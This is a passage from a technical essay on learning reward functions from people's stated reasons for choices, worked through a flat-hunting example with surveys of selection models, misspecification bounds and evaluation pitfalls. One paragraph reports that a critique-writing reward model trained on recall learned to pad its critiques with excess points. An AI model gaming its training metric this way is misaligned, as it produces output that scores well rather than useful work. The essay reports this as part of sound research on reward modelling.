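Advantage weighting uses only the weights and the feature values, which a reward learner works with anyway. The causal-strength models also require an estimate of how common the person thinks each feature is, and a model of communication requires an estimate of the speaker's beliefs about the listener. These extra estimates usually have to be made from very few reasons per person.

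The rule is also easy to compute. The log probability is a concave function of the weights, in both the signed form and the form Basu and colleagues use as a likelihood. Adding the Bradley-Terry term for the choice keeps it concave, so an ordinary hill-climbing optimiser can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. In versions with a β, if a person's reasons are uninformative, β will come out near 0 and the learner will rely on the choices.

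The best argument for the rule is that Basu and colleagues asked "Which feature is most responsible?", which is narrower than "why did you choose A?" If people answer it from a list of features, they can't reply that a friend told them about the flat. Since the question asks them to compare the features, they also have less reason to leave out the commute when the listener already knows about it.

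People seem able to make this kind of comparison. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared the weights people reported with those that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 for films. Many participants had relied on a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights than the participant was.

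Asking for the top feature may also suit people better than asking for numbers. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a kidney, most participants said they weighed features, but they could give only relative weights. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) instead collects a separate preference for each feature, so the person doesn't have to single one out.

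However, the rule requires more than knowing one's weights. It predicts that someone who cares most about the commute will still name the noise if the commutes are nearly the same. Participants in the study of homes reported their weights over 100 choices and did not explain any single choice. Across the studies, only 40% of participants fitted the full weighted sum, and the rest used shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute. For someone who looks only at the commute, every other attribute contributes zero, so almost any selection rule would predict that they name the commute.

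The wording of the question matters too. "Responsible" is a causal word, and in the experiments with urns and rolling balls, rarity affected people's answers to direct questions about causes. The flat hunter might therefore say that the quiet was most responsible for their choice of flat A, but that the commute matters more to them. A question like "which of these counted most for you?" is closer to what the formula describes, and would probably get the answer "the commute" more often.

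## Silence: what a learner concludes about features not named

The person who chose flat A "because it's quiet" did not mention the commute or the rent. A learner that uses advantage weighting assigns a probability to every possible answer, so its formula determines what to infer from the answers the person didn't give. Many other methods have no such formula. They treat the named feature as important and make a separate assumption about the rest.

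This assumption can matter more than the reason itself. In the toy-box example, the learner could tell from the choices only that the size and colour weights add up to 2. Once the person says "because it's bigger", the learner knows that size matters, but weights of 1 and 1 fit that as well as 2 and 0. To rule out colour, it has to infer something from the person's silence about it.

### Treating unnamed features as irrelevant

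*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an early rule of this kind, tested in a game. People watched a learner collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, and sent it comments. After each comment, one learner program updated its estimates for the features the person had mentioned, then lowered its estimates for all the others. Playing with real people, it averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for a program that took comments literally and 44.3% for human learners. But it also interpreted neutral comments such as "pink circles" as praise, so the rule about unmentioned features may explain only part of its advantage over the literal program.

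In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng and colleagues generate extra training data from the features a person doesn't mention. The person chooses between two options and says which features mattered. The program then swaps the values of unnamed features between the options and assumes the person would still choose the same way. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with poison level 0 and height 1 to one with poison level 10 and height 2, and mentions only the poison. The program adds a comparison in which the harmless mushroom has height 2, the poisonous one has height 1, and the person still prefers the harmless one. It does this for every combination of unnamed features, so if the options differ on five of them, one answer produces 31 new comparisons.

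This is the cautious version of the method, which uses only values from the pair the person saw. It assumes that the unnamed features were irrelevant to this choice. A bolder version would assume they are irrelevant in general and let them take any value. The mushrooms in the experiments have six features with three values each, so if someone names one feature, the bolder version can create 59,048 new comparisons. Peng and colleagues used the cautious version and did not compare the two.

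The bold version can be badly wrong about a feature that is the same in both options. If neither flat has mould, someone with asthma will not mention mould, and the bold version would infer that they don't mind it. The cautious version would learn nothing about mould, because swapping two identical values changes nothing.

What people leave out also depends on how far ahead they are thinking. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) introduced the mushroom task in *How to talk so AI will learn* and worked out what a helpful speaker should tell a forager looking at three mushrooms. If the forager will pick only one, the speaker should say something that points to the best of the three. If the forager will go on to pick many more alone, the speaker should describe the value of green mushrooms, because colour matters most in the long run, even though this doesn't help with the present choice. So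 a speaker thinking only about the present choice will leave out features that matter a lot elsewhere. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener who assumed that the speaker was looking further ahead than they were did worse than one who took the words literally. A listener who considered several possibilities for how far ahead the speaker was looking avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions.

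### Swapping the commute and the rent

Suppose a learner applies the cautious version to "because it's quiet". It can swap the commute, the rent or both, which gives three comparisons besides the real one.

| Flat the person supposedly prefers | Other flat | True difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| quiet, close, expensive (the real choice) | noisy, remote, cheap | +0.3 |
| quiet, remote, expensive | noisy, close, cheap | −3.7 |
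| quiet, close, cheap | noisy, remote, expensive | +6.7 |
| quiet, remote, cheap | noisy, close, expensive | +2.7 |

The second row is false because, under the Bradley-Terry rule, the person would choose the quiet, remote and expensive flat only about 2% of the time. The program still adds this comparison with as much confidence as the real choice. If flats in the city had only these two commutes and two rents, the bold version would create 15 new comparisons, five of them false.

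Taken alone, the four comparisons imply that the commute and the rent don't matter. The preferred flat has each combination of short or long commute and low or high rent once, so the best-fitting weights for commute and rent are exactly zero, while the weight for quiet grows until the learner's prior limits it. Only the person's other choices can correct these weights.

The swapped comparisons are all correct only if the named features outweigh all the unnamed ones together, whichever option each unnamed feature originally favoured. This is because one of the swaps always puts every unnamed feature on the side of the rejected option. Here the quiet contributes 1.5, while the commute and the rent add up to 5.2.

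If the person had said "because it's quiet and close to work", the named features would contribute 3.5 and the rent 3.2, so the only possible swap would be correct. Swapping is always safe if the person picks the option with the higher total and names all its advantages, because the advantages must then outweigh the disadvantages. The comparison in the table is false because the person left out an advantage, the short commute.

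### Tests with mushrooms and flights

The simulated users in the mushroom task had rewards that depended on one, three or all six features, and they always reported every feature that mattered. Peng and colleagues combined swapping with a separate question about which mushroom was better on each feature. This combination needed fewer comparisons than choices alone to learn an accurate reward, and it helped most when only one feature mattered.

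The flight task used descriptions that real people had written for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). The flights had eight features, including price, number of stops and airline. GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from each description. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than learning from choices alone, so the omissions in real descriptions did not cancel out its benefits.

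However, people wrote these descriptions to identify the best of three flights. In Lin and colleagues' model, what someone says reflects both their general preferences and the flight they want the listener to pick. They might leave out the price because the three flights cost about the same, so the listener can't infer from the omission how much they care about money.

Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question. The combined method again gave the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. But participants judged mushrooms by reward functions the researchers gave them, after learning how to calculate the scores. They could look up which features counted, whereas someone explaining their own choice has to work this out and then decide what is worth mentioning.

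The participants' reports of effort are hard to interpret. Those who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer and were more frustrated than those who only chose between mushrooms. Another group compared features and also wrote descriptions, but showed no significant increase in time or frustration over those who only chose. It would be odd if extra work made the task easier, so with 12 people in each group, this result may be due to chance.

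### Two weaker assumptions

Hwang and colleagues make weaker assumptions in ReCouPLe, the method they tested on the cubes with swapped colours. A language model turns the stated reason into a list of numbers, the vector ψ. A neural network turns each clip of robot behaviour into a vector φ of the same length. The program then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder at right angles to it:

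φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

For example, if ψ is (1, 0) and φ is (3, 4), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The clip's reward is the product of φ with a third vector, which represents the task description, so the reward also splits into two parts, r∥ and r⊥.

Training minimizes the sum of several penalties. One applies the Bradley-Terry rule to r∥ alone, so that the named reason has to explain the choice by itself. Another limits r∥'s share of the reward, because the network could otherwise put everything into r∥, including features the person never mentioned.

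The penalty for the remainder comes in two versions. Let D∥ be the preferred clip's r∥ minus the rejected clip's, and D⊥ the same difference for the remainder. The equality version assumes that the unnamed features made no difference overall, and its penalty is D⊥². The inequality version assumes only that they made less difference than the named one. Its penalty is

−log [exp(D∥) / (exp(D∥) + exp(D⊥))]

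plus the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for the full reward.

Suppose the method separates quiet perfectly from the other features of the two flats. Then D∥ is 1.5, and D⊥ is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2. The equality version pushes D⊥ to zero, so the choice looks clearer than it was, with a difference of 1.5 instead of 0.3 and a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.57. This is less drastic than swapping, because the commute and the rent can both matter as long as they cancel, for example at +2 and −2.

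The inequality version assumes that 1.5 is greater than −1.2, which is true. Its assumption holds whenever the person chose the option with the higher total and the named feature was pivotal. Without that feature the option would have lost, so D⊥ is negative, and D∥ must be positive to make up for it. This is true of any pivotal feature, so the assumption holds even if people prefer to name the rare one. It can fail when the named feature was not pivotal. If both flats cost the same, D⊥ would be +2, and "because it's quiet" would lead the learner to a false conclusion.

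| Method | What it assumes | For "because it's quiet" | When the assumption is sure to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | the named features outweigh all the others, whichever option those favour | 1.5 > 5.2, false | the person names every advantage |
| Equality | the other features cancel out | −1.2 = 0, false | the other features are tied or worthless to the person |
| Inequality | the named features count for more than the net effect of the others | 1.5 > −1.2, true | the option would have lost without the named features |

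### Results with cubes and pucks

The equality penalty produced most of the improvement in the cube test. With two tasks and swapped colours, a model trained only on choices averaged 71% accuracy. Adding the reasons without any penalty on the remainder raised this to 73%, and adding the equality penalty raised it to 87%. The inequality version reached only 72%. Hwang and colleagues attribute this difference to the simplicity of the test, in which size explained every preference and the rest of the reward varied little. The equality assumption was therefore correct, while the inequality version still allowed colour some influence.

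The benefit also depended on how well the models did with choices alone. With four tasks, choices alone averaged 86% and the equality version of ReCouPLe averaged 88%. When the models had to work from camera images, choices alone averaged 71% on the same four tasks, while both versions of ReCouPLe averaged over 98%.

Not every comparison needs a reason. In the two-task setting, the equality version scored 82% on the picking task when every comparison had a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. It reached 87% when the program phrased the reason in 16 different ways instead of using one stock sentence.

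In the tests where a robot arm moved a puck, the reasons varied. One clip might be better because of a firm grip, but the clips could also differ in how far the puck had moved, so the assumption that they were equal in unnamed features was often false. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a misleading background. In one task, the better clips had a blue floor and the worse ones a grey floor, and in the other task the colours were reversed. They then swapped the colours.

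| Training method | Pushing a puck | Pushing a puck past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone, both tasks together | 37% | 23% |
| Equality version | 71% | 76% |
| Inequality version | 79% | 90% |

The evidence against the equality version is not entirely consistent. Reasons also varied on a new task without the misleading floor, yet the equality version scored 66% there, compared with 63% for the inequality version and 55% for choices alone.

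A program supplied the reasons behind all of these results, so they don't test how people select reasons. The program always gave the true cause for the cubes and used the exponential rule for the pucks. It never picked a reason because the reason was unusual or because the listener didn't know it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy and that their method still needs testing with natural human input.

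### When the learner is wrong about what is relevant

A learner can also misjudge which features a person's words refer to. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with instructions to a robot arm carrying a mug. GPT-4o read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. One version then set the rest to zero. Another kept them but penalised the reward function if adding random noise to them changed the reward.

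Both versions did better than a standard method when the list of relevant numbers was correct. With GPT-4o's lists, the version that deleted numbers did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the softer version still matched or beat the standard method. A learner can't discover that a deleted number matters, however much evidence it sees, but enough demonstrations can outweigh the softer version's penalty. The same argument applies to reasons, so a learner that wrongly concludes that someone doesn't care about their commute should still be able to revise that conclusion when they keep choosing flats close to work.

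### Unticked reasons

When people tick reasons on a list, the learner needs a rule for interpreting empty boxes. Nayak and colleagues, who collected tags such as "safe clearance" for robot routes, train their network to predict a probability for each tag. Their formula penalises any probability above zero for an unticked tag, so it treats an empty box as a "no".

Treating an unticked feature as absent conflicts with how people explain choices, because they name what differs between the options. If both routes are smooth, nobody has a reason to tick "smoothness", but the network sees only the preferred route, so it learns that the label doesn't apply to this smooth route.

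To find out how much the tags helped, Nayak and colleagues trained reward models with and without them. They also tested regularisation, which here means penalising large rewards and sudden changes in reward, and which uses no information from people. A robot then learned to navigate using its ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared routes without knowing which method had produced them.

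| What the reward model used | Robot's success rate (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | How often annotators preferred its routes (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a lot, but regularisation helped at least as much. With regularisation, adding reasons made little difference to the annotators' preferences, and it raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. Some of the benefit of collecting reasons may therefore come from stabilising a model trained on only 350 comparisons, which a simple penalty can do with less effort.

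### Points a critic did not make

Silence raises a similar problem for reward models that judge chatbot answers. Some of these models write a critique of two answers before deciding which is better. Developers usually train them only on whether the decision matches a person's, but with two possible decisions, a model can easily be right for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found flaws in 26% of the critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote when its decision was correct. For this reason, they also reward a model for making the same points as a human critic.

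Recall and precision both measure the overlap between the person's points and the model's. Recall is the share of the person's points that the model also makes, and precision is the share of the model's points that the person also made. Only precision penalizes the model for making a point the person didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues compared these measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro matching the points, recall classified 46 critiques correctly and precision 39, which suggests that many of the points people had left out were reasonable. When Gemini matched only the core points, the two measures were almost equal, at 45 and 44.

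But recall failed as a training target, because the model learned to produce far too many points. Wang and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and gave a bonus to critiques that scored above 0.5 on core points. This discourages padding but can also penalize good critiques. If a person makes one core point, and the model makes the same point and two others, its F1 score is exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus even if all three points are correct.

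Adding the bonus raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but this is not the average of the seven scores it lists.)

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, removed the penalty for additional points. They used 12,000 human critiques to train a program that lists the points a good critique should cover. A second program then marks each point on the list as matched, missing or incorrect, and calculates

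score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Points not on the list don't affect the score, so if the list contains only the person's one point, the critique with two extra points now scores 1. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with Wang and colleagues' method on all seven benchmarks. However, if a critique contains no errors about the listed points, its score depends only on how many it covers, as with recall, so a model could still gain by mentioning everything that might be on the list.

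## Misspecification: how a wrong selection model distorts the reward

Any selection model simple enough for a reward learner to use will be somewhat misspecified, because it won't exactly match how people pick their reasons. The important questions are how far the inferred weights end up from the true ones and whether the learner could detect the error, and we can answer both for the two flats.

### Hearing "because it's quiet" ten times

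Suppose a flat-finding app considers two hypotheses about the person who chose flat A. The first has the true contributions, +2 for the commute and +1.5 for the quiet. The second swaps these two values. The rent contributes −3.2 in both, so both give a total of +0.3 and predict the same choices between flats like A and B. Only the reasons the person gives can lead the app to favour one hypothesis over the other.

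Under advantage weighting, the probability of "because it's quiet" is proportional to e^1.5 if the first hypothesis is true and e^2 if the second is, and the denominator is the same in both cases. Each such answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped weights by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the person gives the same reason for ten pairs of flats like this one, the odds are multiplied by e^5, or about 148. An app that began with equal probabilities would then assign the true weights a probability below 1%.

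A learner that assumed a causal-strength model would have learned nothing from the same ten answers. Flat A needs both advantages under either hypothesis, so both hypotheses give the same scores and the same probability of naming the quiet. This holds exactly only if people imagine themselves always taking the flat with the higher total. If they imagine choosing by the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, and name the quiet or the commute in proportion to its effect size, each answer favours the swapped weights by a factor of about 1.12. Ten answers then favour them by a factor of about 3, still far below 148.

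### Random error and systematic error

Some departures from the assumed rule do less harm. Random error, for example, slows learning but doesn't change its direction. If the person does follow advantage weighting, they almost never name the rent. Among their other answers, 62% mention the commute and 38% the quiet. Some answers support the wrong conclusion, but on average they favour the correct one, and the app needs about 25 of them to reach odds of 20 to 1. If a third of the answers are instead random picks between the two features, it needs about 37.

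Now suppose the person names the quiet nine times for every mention of the commute, because quiet flats are rare. (The ratio is invented.) After about eight answers, the app reaches odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. This is three times faster than it would have reached the truth with a person who followed the rule, because this person's answers are more consistent. The false comparisons that swapping can create are also systematic errors that accumulate with more data.

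### Why more data does not help

With enough data, a misspecified model settles on whichever parameters bring it closest to the process that produced the data. "Closest" here has an exact meaning. If people give answer x with probability p(x), and the model with weights w predicts q(x | w), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x | w))

The divergence D(p ‖ q) is zero if p and q assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the weights w that give the observed answers the highest probability. With unlimited data, these weights maximise the average of ln q(x | w) over the answers people give. That average equals a constant that depends only on people's behaviour, minus D(p ‖ q), so the best-fitting weights minimise the divergence.

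Statisticians call the result the pseudo-true value, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) credits it to Peter Huber (1967) and Halbert White (1982). Bayesian learners usually converge to the same value. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), both kinds of estimate converge to the point of smallest divergence under suitable conditions. However, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where a Bayesian learner needs further assumptions.

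The pseudo-true value may not be the quantity anyone wanted. White, quoted in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026), wrote that an estimate of this value "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". The paper examines when a Bayesian decision-maker should treat the pseudo-true value as the truth. In the setting it studies, this makes sense only if the decision-maker assumed from the start that the model's errors were negligible, and the result no longer holds after small changes to that assumption.

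For the flats, advantage weighting sets the log odds of naming the quiet equal to the quiet's contribution minus the commute's. If the person names the quiet nine times out of ten, the fitted difference is ln 9, or about 2.2 in favour of the quiet. The true difference is 0.5 in favour of the commute. If the app has the value of the rent and has estimated from choices that the commute and the quiet add up to 3.5, it will put the quiet at 2.85 and the commute at 0.65.

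These weights predict both the nine-to-one ratio and how often the person takes flat A, so the divergence is almost zero and the app would find no sign of a problem in the data. Andrews and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an economic model fits everything observed but its parameter is not the effect the economist wanted to know. They also point out that data can show that a model is at least somewhat wrong but can never put an upper limit on how wrong it is.

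### A pair of flats the app gets wrong

The error shows up when the person has to trade quiet against the commute. Flat D is noisy and close to work, flat E is quiet and far away, and they cost the same. The person prefers D by 0.5 and would choose it 62% of the time, but the app predicts that they will choose E 90% of the time. The app would still recommend E if its rent rose enough to lower its value to the person by 2, which would leave them 2.5 worse off in E than in D.

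Choices between flats like D and E can correct the app. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the log odds of choosing E also equal the contribution of the quiet minus that of the commute. The app therefore has to fit the same number to both the 90% of the time that the person names the quiet and the 38% of the time that they choose it over the commute. The best-fitting probability is a weighted average of the two.

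| Choices like D against E, for each reason | Predicted chance of choosing E | Fitted advantage of quiet over the commute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | +2.2 |
| 1 | 64% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 51% | +0.03 |
| 10 | 43% | −0.3 |
| reasons ignored | 38% | −0.5 |

The app gets the order right once it has more than about 3.3 of these choices for each reason, regardless of the total amount of data. With a million choices and a million reasons, the fitted advantage would still be +0.6, with very little uncertainty. More choices between flats like A and B would not help either.

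This is also the first point where the app could detect the problem, because no single difference reproduces both 90% and 38%. A developer who checked the model's predictions of reasons and choices separately would see that both were wrong.

### How much damage can a small error do?

Nine to one is far from what the rule predicts. For demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct weights depends on the kind of error.

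Their negative result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model is as small as you like, even in the situation where the two differ most. The observed actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, but the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the observed actions. A very narrow spike in the probability density can make one exact pedal pressure the most likely while containing almost none of the total probability.

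This construction doesn't carry over to someone picking a reason from a short list. With only three possible answers, two models with a tiny divergence must give nearly the same probability to every answer, so one can't have a spike that the other lacks. Free text leaves more room for a spike, since people can phrase a reason in countless ways.

Hong and colleagues' positive result requires the log probability of an action, under both the model and the person's true behaviour, to curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount c. The squared error, averaged over data sets, is then at most 2/c times the divergence. They describe this condition as natural but give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Someone who names whatever was pivotal also violates it, because their answer stays the same as the weights change, then switches suddenly when a feature stops being pivotal,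 so the log probability does not curve as the condition requires.

A similar bound still applies to the flats. With unlimited data, it holds as long as the learner's own rule is curved. The fitted weights predict the reasons better than the true weights do, but the gap in fit is at most the divergence between people's answers and the rule's predictions at the true weights. This limit on the gap, together with the curvature c, limits how far apart the two sets of weights can be. Here the divergence is 0.60 and c is 0.09 between the true difference and the fitted one, so the error in the difference between quiet and commute can be at most 3.6. The actual error is 2.7. The bound guarantees little unless the rule is already close to what people do.

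Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the task. In another experiment, ten real people steered a lunar lander, often crashing because they didn't allow for gravity. In every case the inferred reward improved steadily as the model of the person became more accurate. This is encouraging, but each experiment inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner could not get a trade-off wrong, as the flat-finding app does.

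*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. It proves that for a very wide class of models, including the exponential one, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders.

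The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate rescale reward functions before comparing them, so that only the ranking of behaviours and the relative sizes of the differences matter. Someone who is almost indifferent behaves nearly the same whichever way their slight preference goes, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. After rescaling, this reversal counts as the largest possible error. Similarly, if the commute contributed 1.51 and the quiet 1.5, the slightest habit of mentioning rare features would reverse their inferred order. But choosing the wrong flat would lower the person's reward by only 0.01, so this sensitivity is less worrying for flats than the theorem alone would imply.

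They also show that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future can infer a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This doesn't matter for a choice between two finished options, but it could when people explain why they preferred one robot clip to another, because their reasons may refer to what would have happened after the clip ended.

### Which errors are harmless?

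Some wrong models still lead to the right behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which ones, assuming unlimited data. A learner that assumes the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, at a rate set by β, will still infer a reward with the right best actions as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the learner has to correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong β. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

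The corresponding condition for reasons would be that people most often name the feature that contributes most. Advantage weighting would then at least rank the right feature first. The flat hunter doesn't meet this condition, because they usually name the quiet, which isn't the largest contribution.

Even when people meet the condition, the guarantee is less useful for explanations than for actions. A robot only has to find the best action, but a flat-finding app has to add up the contributions of all the features, so finding the most important one isn't enough. Suppose the commute matters more to a person than the quiet, and they name it 99 times out of 100. With β fixed at 1, the fitted difference between the two contributions is ln 99, or about 4.6. The contributions must still add up to 3.5, so the app puts the commute at 4.05 and the quiet at −0.55, as if the person liked noise.

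A wrong β is harmless when a learner has only choices, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. When the learner also has reasons, the choices fix the scale of the weights, so a wrong β for the reasons distorts the trade-offs. In the last example, a β of about 9 for the reasons would have removed the error. The formula of Hwang and colleagues has no β, so a learner that used it could not make this adjustment.

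### Assuming that people choose their words carefully

A learner can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares "literal" people, who just pursue their own goal, with "pedagogic" people, who act to show the learner what the goal is. It also compares literal learners, which expect people to be literal, with pedagogic learners, which expect them to be pedagogic.

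"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" proves that treating a literal person as a teacher is never better, and may be worse, than treating a teacher as a literal person. A literal learner, which assumes the person is literal, does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because a teacher by definition gives that learner evidence that is at least as good. With a literal person, the literal learner by definition does at least as well as any other learner, including a pedagogic one, which assumes the person is a teacher.

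To test this, Milli and Dragan used data from sixty people who had moved through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. As expected, the pedagogic learner did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model fitted only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) also reports that a learner did much worse when it wrongly assumed that its teacher planned ahead.

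The proof applies whenever the person and the learner both want the learner to infer correctly, so it applies to stated reasons as well as to routes. A literal learner that hears "because it's quiet" concludes that the quiet contributed to the choice. A pragmatic learner also concludes that the commute can't have mattered much, because the person would have mentioned it. In the flat hunter's case, the first conclusion is true but the second is false. But the proof compares average results, so the pragmatic reading would still be better when the speaker does choose words for the learner's benefit.

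It seems natural to fix the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's routes far better, but the learner's inferences did not improve. They then showed with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring what lies behind it. Their example has two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations. The first model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the second does. But when each model is used backwards, to infer the goals from the actions, the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125 and the second gives them 0.148. (The paper has a slightly different expression for the last figure, apparently because of a misprint in an exponent.)

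The selection model that better predicts the reasons people give may not be better at recovering their weights. Researchers choosing between two models would therefore also have to check the inferred weights against something else, such as choices between flats like D and E.

### Guessing the wrong list of answers

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person had. They give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

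Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating a route through a grid. Each person picked the best route they knew of, but the robot assumed they knew a different set of routes. The table gives the average regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that assumed the correct set. A negative number means the wrong assumption helped.

| Routes the robot assumed | Did the person know the best route? | Average regret |
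|---|---|---|
| some missing | yes | 0.04 |
| some extra | yes | −0.04 |
| some missing and some extra | yes | −0.001 |
| some extra | no | 0.23 |
| some missing and some extra | no | 2.06 |

A wrong set did little harm on average when the person knew the best route. The worst results came when the person didn't know the best route and the robot's set also left out some routes they did know. The person's route can then be the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Regret reached 24.7 in one case.

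The same errors can occur with reasons. Suppose the app asks the flat hunter to tick a reason on a menu, and "short commute" is so far down that they never see it. They tick "quiet", and would have done so whatever they thought of the commute. The app assumes they saw the whole menu, so it counts each tick as evidence for the swapped weights, again by a factor of 1.65. The reversal can also happen. Suppose someone writes "it's quiet" after weighing the quiet against the light, and the app has no feature for light but tracks three others that mattered more to them than the quiet. The app will rank quiet first, although it is the least important feature on its list.

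Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because extra options helped slightly when the person knew the best one. This advice may not apply to the reasons people give for a choice. If people name the reason that contributed most, a longer list of possible reasons helps, because everything they left out mattered less. But if they leave out reasons because those reasons are common, obvious or already known to the listener, every extra reason on the list is another feature the learner will undervalue.

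### Testing a rule on its own output

These results make it important to know how reward learners do when their selection model is wrong, but most of the available tests can't show this. When Basu and colleagues simulated drivers who named the most important feature, they generated the answers with the same formula that the learner used to interpret them. Good results in such a test show that the mathematics works and that the answers contain useful information if people follow the formula, but they aren't evidence that people follow it.

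Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from measurements call this the "inverse crime", a name from David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned against using the same model to generate test data and to interpret it. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of a body with electric currents, recommends generating the test data with an independent model. Researchers still take this precaution. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for problems such as seismic imaging, was trained on simulations of one numerical accuracy and tested on measurements simulated at another.

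Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defends, up to a point, testing a solver on data generated by the model it assumes. Such a test can reveal that several answers fit equally well, which is worth knowing before collecting real measurements. For example, it would show that choices between flats like A and B can't separate the commute from the quiet. In Wirgin's example of differing models, the data come from a formula with a squared term, but the solver assumes a straight line and finds a single, wrong answer. With equal coefficients and a true value of 0.5, it finds 0.75. Wirgin takes this worse reconstruction as a reason not to insist on different models. But people don't use the learner's formula, so a reward learner needs a test that shows how much worse the reconstruction gets when the models differ.

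Simulated feedback is common in reward learning, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that earlier work usually generated it from the true reward function. The puck experiments by Hwang and colleagues are only partly circular, because their learner does not use the exponential rule that generated the reasons. But that rule favours large contributions, so the reasons it generates still tend to suit the learner's inequality version.

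Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a reward learner assumes one rule for selecting reasons while people, real or simulated, follow another. In the closest test, Basu and colleagues made simulated drivers more or less random than the learner expected, but this covers only random error. The drivers also answered every comparison without a mistake. If the flat hunter were that consistent, they would pick flat D over flat E every time, and the app would need fewer than one such choice per reason to get the order right. A test with error-free choices could therefore make a bad selection rule look harmless.

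## Better selection models and better questions

When a user says they chose a flat "because it's quiet", a flat-finding app can improve on advantage weighting by using a selection model that accounts for how rare each cause is and who is listening. It can also ask a question that leaves the user fewer causes to choose from.

### Adding causal strength and informativeness

The experiments suggest that at least three things affect which feature a person names: its contribution, its causal strength, and how much it helps the listener. A simple way to combine them is

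P(j named) ∝ exp(a × contributionⱼ + b × strengthⱼ + c × informativenessⱼ)

When b and c are zero, this is advantage weighting with a in place of β. The formula was constructed from the evidence and is not an established method, so the coefficients below are only examples.

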